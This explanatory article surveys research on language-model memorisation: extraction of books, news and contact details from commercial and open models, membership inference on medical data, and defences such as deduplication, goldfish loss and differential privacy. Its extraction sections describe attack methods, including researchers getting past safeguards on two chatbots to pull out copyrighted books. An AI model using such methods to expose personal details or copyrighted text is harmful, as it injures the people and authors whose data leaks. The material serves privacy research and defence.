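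Memorised text can be impractical to extract. If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing a passage on each try, a 95% chance of getting one exact copy would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call memorised text "extractable" only if someone could obtain it in a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, and 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. Even then, the person extracting the text needs the 50 tokens that come before each passage.

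The book results are less certain than the Wikipedia ones. Each threshold comes from one other book, so its false-positive rate is unknown, and an author's later novel may be more or less predictable than an earlier one. But the main result does not depend on the exact threshold. Even with the threshold raised a hundred thousandfold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

Cooper and colleagues reply to the sceptics that extraction is good evidence of memorisation if the tester compares the results with those for matched unseen text. They also suspect that some supposedly unseen passages in the sceptics' experiments were near-copies of training text, which would make memorisation look like prediction.

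The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Morris and colleagues tested web passages that had no duplicates in the training data, while a bestseller has probably reached a model many times, in copies, extracts and quotations. Their experiments also show how much an extraction test can miss. In some cases they could not extract any passages but could still tell training passages from unseen ones, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, by checking which had a lower loss.

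## What have outsiders recovered from models' training data?

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's weights or training data, but they can send prompts and look for training text in the replies. Researchers have recovered contact details, news articles and nearly whole novels this way, though mostly by trying much harder than an ordinary user would.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and eleven co-authors gave the first practical demonstration that training data could be recovered from a language model, using OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text with the model and selected 1,800 passages that it predicted with suspicious ease. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 600 of these were word-for-word training text, and that some contained personal contact details. That is a third of the most suspicious passages, so the share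 for GPT-2's ordinary output would be far lower.

The same methods worked poorly on chatbots, which developers have trained to answer users instead of continuing their text. In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour and produce training data at 150 times the normal rate, as Rijo recounts. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They described two ways of undoing a chatbot's training and recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products. Chatbot training had evidently made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

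### Whole books from commercial models

The longest passage recovered in the 2023 attack was slightly over 4,000 characters, or a few pages of a novel. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost entire books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. This worked directly on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, but the researchers first had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

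They measured

share recovered = words in long matching passages / words in the book

A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words in the right order, with small gaps at most. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
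| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The experiments recovered an unusually large share of this book. Claude also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and two books that are out of copyright, but most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words.

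The researchers couldn't check the companies' training data, so they also tested the four models on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening. One book is a small comparison group, but chance is not a plausible explanation for thousands of matching words.

The table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each. GPT-4.1's low figure is also partly due to its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more when they started again at the beginning of each chapter.

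All four companies have since released newer models, which the study didn't test. The researchers warned the companies in September 2025 and found in December that their method still worked on some of the systems. If the method recovered less from a current model, that model might have memorised less or might just refuse more reliably.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported recovering up to 85–90% of copyrighted books from models that its researchers had fine-tuned on other books. They split each test book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at half its length. A fine-tuned model then wrote 100 passages from each summary. The researchers counted any run of five or more words that matched the book as recovered, wherever in the book it came from.

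In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the study of four commercial models, argues that this procedure can't support the headline figure. Cooper first objects that five words are too few, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from any novel. Researchers normally require a match of 50 tokens. Chance matches also add up when a model writes 100 times as much text as the book contains. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the criticised paper reported that 20–51% of the book was memorised, although no single output had copied more than 20 words in a row from its excerpt.

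Cooper also objects that the summaries may reveal the text. The paper discounts runs of five words that appear in the prompt, but a model can combine the prompt's words differently. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains the same eight words, they count as memorised, although any competent writer might have produced them from that summary.

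Two of the paper's results weaken this objection. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels still reproduced text by other authors, so they weren't simply imitating the style of the author they were tested on. Models fine-tuned on made-up stories matched less of the books, which suggests that the task alone doesn't explain the results.

Cooper replies that the Murakami test still used summaries of the book. In the other test, GPT-4o matched 6.3% of *The Handmaid's Tale* before any fine-tuning and 19.4% after training on made-up stories, while its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% is close to nothing, as the paper suggests, similar figures elsewhere probably shouldn't count as memorisation either. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, as in the matched comparisons described earlier, would show how many matches are false.

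Cooper helped develop rival measures and so isn't a neutral judge, but these objections rest largely on the paper's own figures. Cooper does accept that the longer passages, of up to about 460 words, are real extraction. An earlier experiment had also used fine-tuning to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. The paper is good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, but the 85–90% figure doesn't measure how much of a book a model has memorised.

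The recovered fragments would not replace the book for a reader, who would need a copy of it to put them in order. The difference between recovering fragments and replacing the book matters in practice because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

### Where the 0.00012% comes from

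The *New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, and one disputed question is how often ChatGPT repeats them. The figure of 0.00012% comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). An expert working for the company searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the plaintiffs' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying:

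24 / 20,000,000 = 0.0000012 = 0.00012%

OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest copied passages had 29 and 43 words. OpenAI gives a similar figure for books, at most 0.00007% of conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

These rates describe how often users receive copied text, which depends on what they ask for and what the company blocks. At 0.00012%, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies of the plaintiffs' articles. The rates are weak evidence of how much text is in the weights. When experts for some of the plaintiffs tried to extract articles, they used more than 250 million prompts and had access to models unavailable to the public. OpenAI reports that the experts recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text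 of each of those.

In July 2026, The New York Times (2026) and the other news plaintiffs asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, arguing that the company had failed to preserve other records that would have shown systematic copying. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge had already ordered OpenAI in March to hand over 88 million outputs from before it introduced a filter against such copying. Outputs from after the filter was introduced could show a low rate of copying even if the model had memorised many articles.

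According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. OpenAI doesn't name the study there.

### Contact details in five languages

Copying a few words of a newspaper article may do little harm, but copying a ten-digit phone number can be harmful. A phone number is also too short for the 50-token test, so researchers have to ask instead whether anyone could have guessed it.

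Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, gathered 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles from a public collection of English web pages. They gave seven open models the 200 tokens that came before each contact detail and checked whether the models produced the correct detail next. They then repeated the test with the prompts translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German.

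Here are the numbers of correct details for two of the models. GPT-J learned mainly from English text, whereas Llama 3.2 is multilingual.

| Model and type of detail | English prompt | French prompt | German prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, email addresses | 726 | 121 | 109 |
| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 18 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, email addresses | 329 | 195 | 183 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, phone numbers | 388 | 111 | 55 |

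GPT-J supplied 15% of the email addresses and 16.5% of the phone numbers when given the original English text. As a share of the details tested, phone numbers leaked most in five of the seven models. The paper says that Twitter handles leaked at the highest rates, but they led only in raw counts, because there were more handles to find.

The translated prompts matter because a developer might test a privacy safeguard only in English. For each type of detail, the researchers searched the web for 200 of the translated prompts and found no copies, so the models had probably never seen them. Multilingual models still recovered many of the details. With an Italian prompt, the larger Llama model produced 91% as many Twitter handles as with the English prompt.

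The models may have guessed some of these details correctly. Handles and email addresses often contain the person's name, which the preceding text may mention in any language. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and success with them fell much more when the prompts were in other languages. Even so, the 111 correct numbers that Llama 3.2 3B gave after French prompts are hard to explain without memorisation.

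The exact content of the prompt mattered more than its language. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English text, the number of correct email addresses and handles fell to between a quarter and a third of the original. With a reworded prompt in another language, it fell to about a tenth. An attacker who knows only a person's name and employer would therefore do much worse than these experiments suggest. The people most at risk are those whose details have disappeared from a web page while the surrounding text is still available.

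### Filling the gaps in redacted emails

Publishing documents with the personal details blacked out carries a similar danger. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied diffusion language models, which are unusually well suited to filling such gaps. Most language models generate text from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with missing tokens and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides.

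The researchers fine-tuned two of these models on 10,000 Enron emails, then hid the email addresses and phone numbers and asked the models to restore them. The models restored a share 2.5 to 4.5 times as large as when they were given only the text before each gap. One of them, LLaDA-8B, restored 40.5% of the email addresses. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, restored 35.9% from the preceding text alone, but it restored more than LLaDA did when the researchers also used the text after the gap to choose among its guesses.

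A company could face this problem if it trained a model on its emails and a court later released redacted copies. However, the experiment favoured the attacker, because Wang and Asokan trained the models on the same emails five times to make sure there would be enough memorisation to measure. A model trained on each email only once would probably leak much less.

### Booking details from a customer-service bot

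Companies also fine-tune models on conversations with customers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, tested what such a model might reveal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 conversations about services such as restaurants, hotels and taxis. The conversations came from a public research dataset, so no real company's customers were at risk.

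A booking bot of this kind keeps a short record of what the customer wants, such as the restaurant, the time, the number of people and a phone number. Developers train it to write these records, so it can memorise them even though it never learns to reproduce the customer's own words. The researchers got the bot to generate records without any conversation, removed duplicates, and kept the 100 that looked most like training data. They then calculated

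precision = generated items that appear in the training data / all generated items

At best, 67% of individual details and 26% of whole records were correct. When the researchers supplied part of a real record, the best results rose to 100% of individual details and over 70% of whole records. Someone who knew where a person was staying might therefore find out where they had booked dinner.

These percentages overstate the leak. A detail counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training data, so "Italian" or "19:00" would count even if the bot had only learned what people usually order and when. A record counted as correct if all its details matched part of a real one, and in the tests without a starting record, the correct ones contained only about two details on average. A record with only "Italian" and "town centre" would match what many customers want. The results would be more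 worrying if the bot had often matched a phone number to the right booking.

The attack also requires more access than a customer normally has. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the start of the bot's internal record and see the probabilities of its next words. They suggest that an employee or outside contractor might get fragments of records from system logs. That is plausible, but the attack is then mainly a reason to restrict access to the bot's internal functions and logs.

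### Membership inference

Attackers can learn sensitive information without extracting any training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has all or part of a record tests whether it was in a model's training data. If that data came from patients with Huntington's disease, anyone who finds a person's record in it has probably learned their diagnosis.

The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low, but predictable text also has a low loss. A stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack, corrects for this by training other models, some with the record and some without it:

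score = likelihood of the observed loss if the model trained on the record / likelihood if it didn't

Suppose the model's loss on a record is 2.0. Comparison models that trained on the record have an average loss of 2.1, and those that didn't have an average of 2.6. If losses in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a loss of 2.0 is about 80 times as likely for a model that trained on the record as for one that didn't. If the averages were instead 2.55 and 2.6, a loss of 2.5 would be only 1.1 times as likely, so the attacker would learn almost nothing.

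Large language models are usually closer to the second case, as they may see a document once among trillions of tokens. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes a benchmark on which existing tests often did little better than guessing. The benchmark took its seen and unseen texts from different parts of the same dataset, which critics argued made the two groups unrealistically similar.

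Many of the more impressive results from membership tests had the opposite flaw, because the texts outside the training data were newer than those in it. A program that only counted words could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly without using the model. Membership tests were also of limited use for extraction. When Al Sahili and colleagues used them to choose the real continuation of a passage from several that a model had generated, most did about as well as picking the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

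A 2025 study led by Jamie Hayes tried the likelihood ratio attack on language models with up to a billion weights. Al Sahili and colleagues report that the attack could succeed, but had limited success when the model had gone through its training data only once. The records that were easiest to identify as training data also weren't necessarily the easiest to extract. Even if nobody can extract a patient's record, a developer still has to check whether someone could tell that it was in the training data.

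The strongest recent results come from medicine. The Russian news article *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* led by Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich. The researchers tested membership inference on seven medical datasets, including scans, heart recordings and electronic patient records. For some patients, the team could tell almost without error whether a model had trained on their data. These results may not carry over to large chatbots, which learn from far more varied data.

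Patients from groups with little representation in the data were at greater risk because their records stood out. The factors included race, sex, type of insurance and certain diseases. An ordinary privacy check can miss this because it averages over all patients. Suppose an attack is always right about 1% of patients and right half the time about the rest. Its overall accuracy is 50.5%, which is so close to chance that it hides the risk to the 1%.

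According to Antipov, the attacker may need only part of a blood test or heart recording from a hacked laboratory. Removing patients' names from the training data doesn't prevent the attack, since the attacker already knows whose test or recording it is.

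## How can training be changed so that a model leaks less?

A developer can protect people in the training data by removing their details before training, or by limiting how much any one text affects the model during training. Simple measures prevent much of the word-for-word copying. Only differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about a record, but so far it has made models noticeably worse.

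### Finding and removing personal data

A model can't memorise a record that was never in its training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) write in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that bank passwords and medical records should never be included. But private details are also scattered through useful web pages, so developers run programs that find and mask them.

Older detectors use rules. A rule for card numbers might require 16 digits near a word such as "Visa". Rules work well when the format is fixed. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the patterns in Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, caught every social security number and IP address, while a language model did not. Rules work less well for information with no fixed format, such as a sentence about someone's religion. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented documents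 in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health details and criminal offences, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. For shortened details such as "J. Smith", the figures were 2% and 84%.

Running a large language model over trillions of tokens would be very expensive, so companies have built smaller detectors. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run on a laptop. OpenAI retrained a small language model to read the text on both sides of each token and label the token, for example as "private phone" or "nothing private". The filter then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, which makes it less likely to mask only half a phone number.

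On a public benchmark, the filter found 98% of the personal data, and 94% of what it flagged was correct. At that rate, a filter would miss a million phone numbers in a dataset that contained 50 million.

The filter did worse on OpenAI's harder tests. It found 92% of phone numbers that followed a clue such as "This is my home landline number", but only 32% of those without one. It missed about a third of details whose digits were spelled out as words. It also had trouble when a text introduced "marigold" as a code word for an account number and gave the number much later.

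In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter on 32 benchmarks. On medical questions it found 82% of the personal data, but only 32% of what it flagged was correct, partly because the benchmark counts only details about the person asking. The filter did much better with email addresses than with people's names, and it missed nearly all names in Ukrainian and Farsi text. OpenAI had reported good results on Russian and Arabic text that it generated itself. Uppala's texts probably named many public figures, whom the filter is meant to leave alone, but this can't fully explain the missed names, because the filter did far better on the English part of the same benchmark.

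Detectors are hard to compare because people disagree about what counts as personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a benchmark that labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. With the same output, the paper's detector found 91% of driving licence numbers under the paper's definition and 31% under the benchmark's. The detector has 141 million weights and ran 2 to 10 times as fast as three larger detectors, including OpenAI's, so it could scan everything first and pass doubtful cases to a slower model.

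Masking names and numbers doesn't make a text anonymous. "The mayor's youngest daughter" identifies someone without any of the eight kinds of detail that Privacy Filter masks, and OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool. Removing some people's details from the training data can also lead a model to memorise other people's, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. A developer who removes data on request therefore has to test the new model for other leaks.

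### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text most readily, and web data contains a lot of it. Lee and colleagues found that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a popular collection of web pages, even though the collection's makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

The team used two methods. One finds exact copies with the kind of sorted index that OLMoTrace uses. The index puts identical passages next to each other, so a program only has to compare neighbours. When a passage of at least 50 tokens repeats, the program keeps one copy and deletes the rest.

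The other method finds pages that are nearly the same, such as flight adverts that differ only in the city and date. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and calculates

similarity = runs that both pages contain / runs that either page contains

Suppose two 100-word pages differ in a single word in the middle. Each page has 96 five-word runs, and the changed word appears in five of them. The pages share 91 of the 101 distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.90.

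C4 has 360 million pages, so comparing every pair would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. The program instead computes a short signature for each page and compares two pages in detail only if parts of their signatures match. For pages with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

That is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8 but only 1.6% for 0.6, so the program catches close copies and ignores most other pairs.

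Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original and the cleaned data, then generated text from them without a prompt. With the original data, 1.9% of the output tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-copies reduced this share to 0.19%, and removing exact copies reduced it to 0.14%. The models trained on cleaned data were no worse at predicting new text, and sometimes better.

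Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, explain why the effect is so large. Models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, so deleting nine of the ten copies cuts the risk far more than tenfold. A million samples from Lee's model trained on the original data contained 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data, compared with 68,090 in a million samples from the model trained without exact duplicates. When the latter model repeated training text, however, the best membership test detected it almost as reliably as it did for the model trained on the original data.

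These models are old and small, but newer work still links memorisation to repetition. In one test with chatbot conversations as training data, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the number of copies of a text was a better predictor of memorisation than the model's loss.

Cleaning always misses some copies, though. Carlini and colleagues point out that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text is imperfect, and that people can reasonably define a duplicate in different ways. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a tenth of the passages that occurred 32 times in The Pile had more than 32 further near-copies. Each near-copy adds about 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, according to a summary of that research in *Merlin* (2026).

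Some developers now also remove texts that have almost the same meaning. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a project on small models for personal devices, deleted exact copies and then texts that a separate model scored as nearly identical in meaning. This removed 11.6% of the tokens. Such cleaning matters for program code because a model can reproduce what a function does using different code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) linked that kind of copying in Python mainly to training examples with similar meanings, rather than to near-identical text.

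These methods don't reliably remove a phone number that appears on 50 differently worded pages, because the number is much shorter than 50 tokens and the pages aren't similar enough. A developer can search for repeated details directly and delete the texts that contain them, but this also removes useful text. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) proposes a way to repeat email addresses less often in fine-tuning data without shrinking the dataset.

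### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Developers can also change what training rewards. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave some tokens out of the loss:

goldfish loss = −(1/number of kept tokens) × Σ over kept tokens of log p(token | all tokens before it)

Training can drop some of a passage's tokens from the loss. The model still reads these tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them at that point in the passage. When it later generates the passage, it has to predict them without that training. If training drops 2% of tokens, or about ten in a 500-token passage, and the model predicts each correctly half the time, it will get all ten right about once in 1,000 tries.

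The program has to leave out the same tokens every time a passage comes up, or the model would learn in one pass what it had missed in another. The program therefore chooses them with a fixed calculation on the preceding tokens. If a near-copy has one changed word, the program can leave out different tokens, and the model can then learn the ones it missed in the original. The method therefore works best on data without near-copies.

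*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method on books, dropping 2% of tokens. After 128 exposures to a passage, a normally trained model with eight billion weights usually scored above 0.95 for overlap with the original continuation, where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as normally trained ones on general benchmarks. *Apertus* (2025) used this loss to pretrain an open model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, so it is practical at large scale.

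The goldfish loss is much better suited to novels than to phone numbers. If a phone number takes five tokens and training drops 2% of tokens from the loss at random, there is about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that it drops none of those five. The model can then memorise the whole number.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. The result is partly random anyway, since training involves random choices, so the definition compares probabilities. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training method, and S any set of models it might produce. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

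P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this standard definition. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record would make no difference, and a model trained this way on every record would learn nothing.

Suppose ε is 2, δ is 0, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on a certain record. The odds are 1 to 1. Studying the model can multiply them by at most e², or about 7.39, which raises the probability to at most 7.39/8.39, or 88%. An observer who started at 1% could get to at most about 7%. These limits hold even if the observer has the model's weights and knows every other record in the dataset.

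The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the observer who started at 50% could in principle become 99.97% sure, although real attacks may fall far short of that.

The other number, δ, allows for rare failures and should be tiny. A method that published each record with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition with a δ of one in a million.

The guarantee also holds no matter what people later do with the model or how they prompt it, as long as they don't go back to the training data. But it doesn't stop the model from learning patterns that many records share. If a model learns from thousands of patients that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can apply that to a smoker whose record was never in the data.

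### Training with clipping and noise

The usual method, called DP-SGD, changes ordinary training so as to hide each example's contribution:

1. Pick a batch of training examples at random.
2. Calculate the gradient (the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights) for each example separately, instead of for the whole batch at once.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to C and keep its direction.
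4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise from a bell curve to every number in the average, then use the result to update the weights.
6. Add this update's privacy loss to a running account, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

For a model with two weights, an example's gradient might be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the clipping limit C is 1, clipping shrinks the gradient to (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. This limits how much any one text, however unusual, can change the weights in a single update.

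Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained this way from the start, shows how the noise can hide one example without hiding what many examples share. Its batches contained about 518,000 examples on average, so one example could shift the average by at most C/518,000. The noise on each weight was typically about 0.61 times that maximum. If all the examples pulled in the same direction, they could shift the average by as much as C, about 840,000 times the typical noise on any one weight. The model can therefore learn grammar and common facts, while the noise mostly hides a detail that appears in only one example.

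The privacy calculation takes into account that an observer doesn't know which batches contained a given example. Without this, the total privacy loss calculated over VaultGemma's 100,000 updates would be far too high to give a meaningful guarantee.

The method takes a lot of computation because the program has to clip each example's gradient separately and use very large batches. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 chips and used shorter sequences to make the large batches practical.

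### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion weights, trained on the same data as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. It has a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a whole document or a person.

The researchers ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. The test can miss text that a model would produce only after many tries, but the differential privacy guarantee also covers that text.

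VaultGemma is much less capable than a recent model of the same size. These are its scores on three benchmarks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team concluded that private training in 2025 produced models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than from private training.

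VaultGemma was the largest open language model with private pretraining when Google released it, and no larger one appears to have followed in 2026. Commercial chatbots have many times more weights, so nobody has shown what a private model of their size could do.

Training with differential privacy also makes models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data but with twice as many weights. GPT-2 got 39.1%, although it predates all of these articles.

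One reason is that noise spreads a model's probabilities over more tokens, which makes it more likely to pick a wrong word. In another experiment, the researchers trained an older model on 30 invented facts. Without private training, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε at 13 or less, even that wasn't enough. Those thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma, which was trained with far larger batches, but they show how hard it is for a private model to learn a rare fact.

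### Repeated facts and later fine-tuning

A guarantee for one sequence says much less about a fact that appears in several. If a secret appears in k sequences, removing it means changing all k of them, and each can multiply the observer's odds by e^ε:

limit on the change in odds = e^(kε)

With ε at 2, two copies raise the limit on the observer's certainty from 88% to 98%, and seven copies raise it to almost 100%. VaultGemma's training data included some documents up to seven times, though most sources contributed each document fewer than three times, and the guarantee treats every copy as a separate sequence. The model doesn't necessarily leak the heavily repeated documents, but the guarantee provides very little assurance about them. Because duplicates weaken the guarantee, Kandpal and colleagues recommend removing them even before private training.

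A developer could instead protect each person by treating everything about them as one record. This is feasible for a company that stores customers' messages by account number. It is much harder for web text, because nobody has a list of all the pages that mention a given person. Protecting each person this way also requires more noise or more people for the same ε, since one person's data can fill many sequences.

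The guarantee covers only the data used in private training. If a bank fine-tunes VaultGemma on customers' emails without DP-SGD, the model can memorise them. To protect the emails, the bank has to use DP-SGD for fine-tuning too, with a separate ε.

Private fine-tuning alone does not protect what the model memorised in pretraining. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. If the same record appears in both stages, its privacy losses add up, so an ε of 2 in pretraining and 8 in fine-tuning gives a combined limit of 10.

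Fine-tuning shows the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new Wikipedia articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims about those topics were correct without privacy protection, 33.8% with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so the model fine-tuned with ε = 8 showed no sign of having learned anything from them. On science topics, private fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points.

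### Auditing the guarantee

The privacy guarantee holds only if the software implements the mathematics correctly. If a programmer clips the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, training runs normally but the guarantee no longer applies. Auditors can look for such mistakes by planting canaries, the made-up records described earlier.

Suppose an auditor invents 2,000 records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data. After training, the auditor runs a membership test on all of them. The definition of differential privacy limits how well any such test can do, so the results give a minimum for ε:

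ε ≥ ln[(share of planted records flagged − δ) / share of withheld records flagged]

If the test flags 30% of the planted records and 1% of the withheld ones, ε is at least ln 30, or 3.4, which would cast doubt on a developer's claim that ε is 2. With about 1,000 records in each group, chance could explain part of the difference, but the minimum would still be about 2.7 if the results for different records are independent. They may not be, since all the records went into one model. The cleanest audit is to train many models, some with a particular record and some without it, but this would cost far too much for a large language model.

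An audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it. If the test flagged 2% of the planted records and 1% of the withheld ones, the lower bound on ε would be only 0.7. The true value might be 2, or even 20 if the test was too weak to detect the leakage. The VaultGemma report doesn't include an audit with planted records, so readers have to trust that Google implemented the method correctly.

Planted text can also help researchers study training that has no formal guarantee. For *Hubble* (2025), researchers trained models of one and eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted texts. They also trained six models that saw the planted texts only at certain stages. Because the models are otherwise matched, researchers can measure how model size, the amount of other data and timing affect memorisation. A developer could compare defences in the same way, but would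 have to plant the kind of text they want to protect. A method that stops a model from reciting paragraphs may not stop it from repeating a phone number.

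## Can data be removed or blocked once a model is trained?

A developer can remove someone's data from a model by training a new one without it, but this costs far too much to do for every request. The cheaper options are to adjust the finished model or block some of its outputs. Either can stop a chatbot from repeating the data in normal use, but researchers have often recovered it afterwards.

### Do weights contain personal data?

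The right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, in certain circumstances, that an organisation delete their personal data. If a shop has trained a language model on its customers' records, deleting a record from its database may not be enough. What else the shop must do depends partly on whether the model's weights also count as personal data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models don't store personal data. The commissioner's reason was that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported. People could still ask a chatbot's provider to correct or delete personal data in its inputs and outputs, according to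 Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. On this view, the provider wouldn't have to correct or delete anything in the model's weights.

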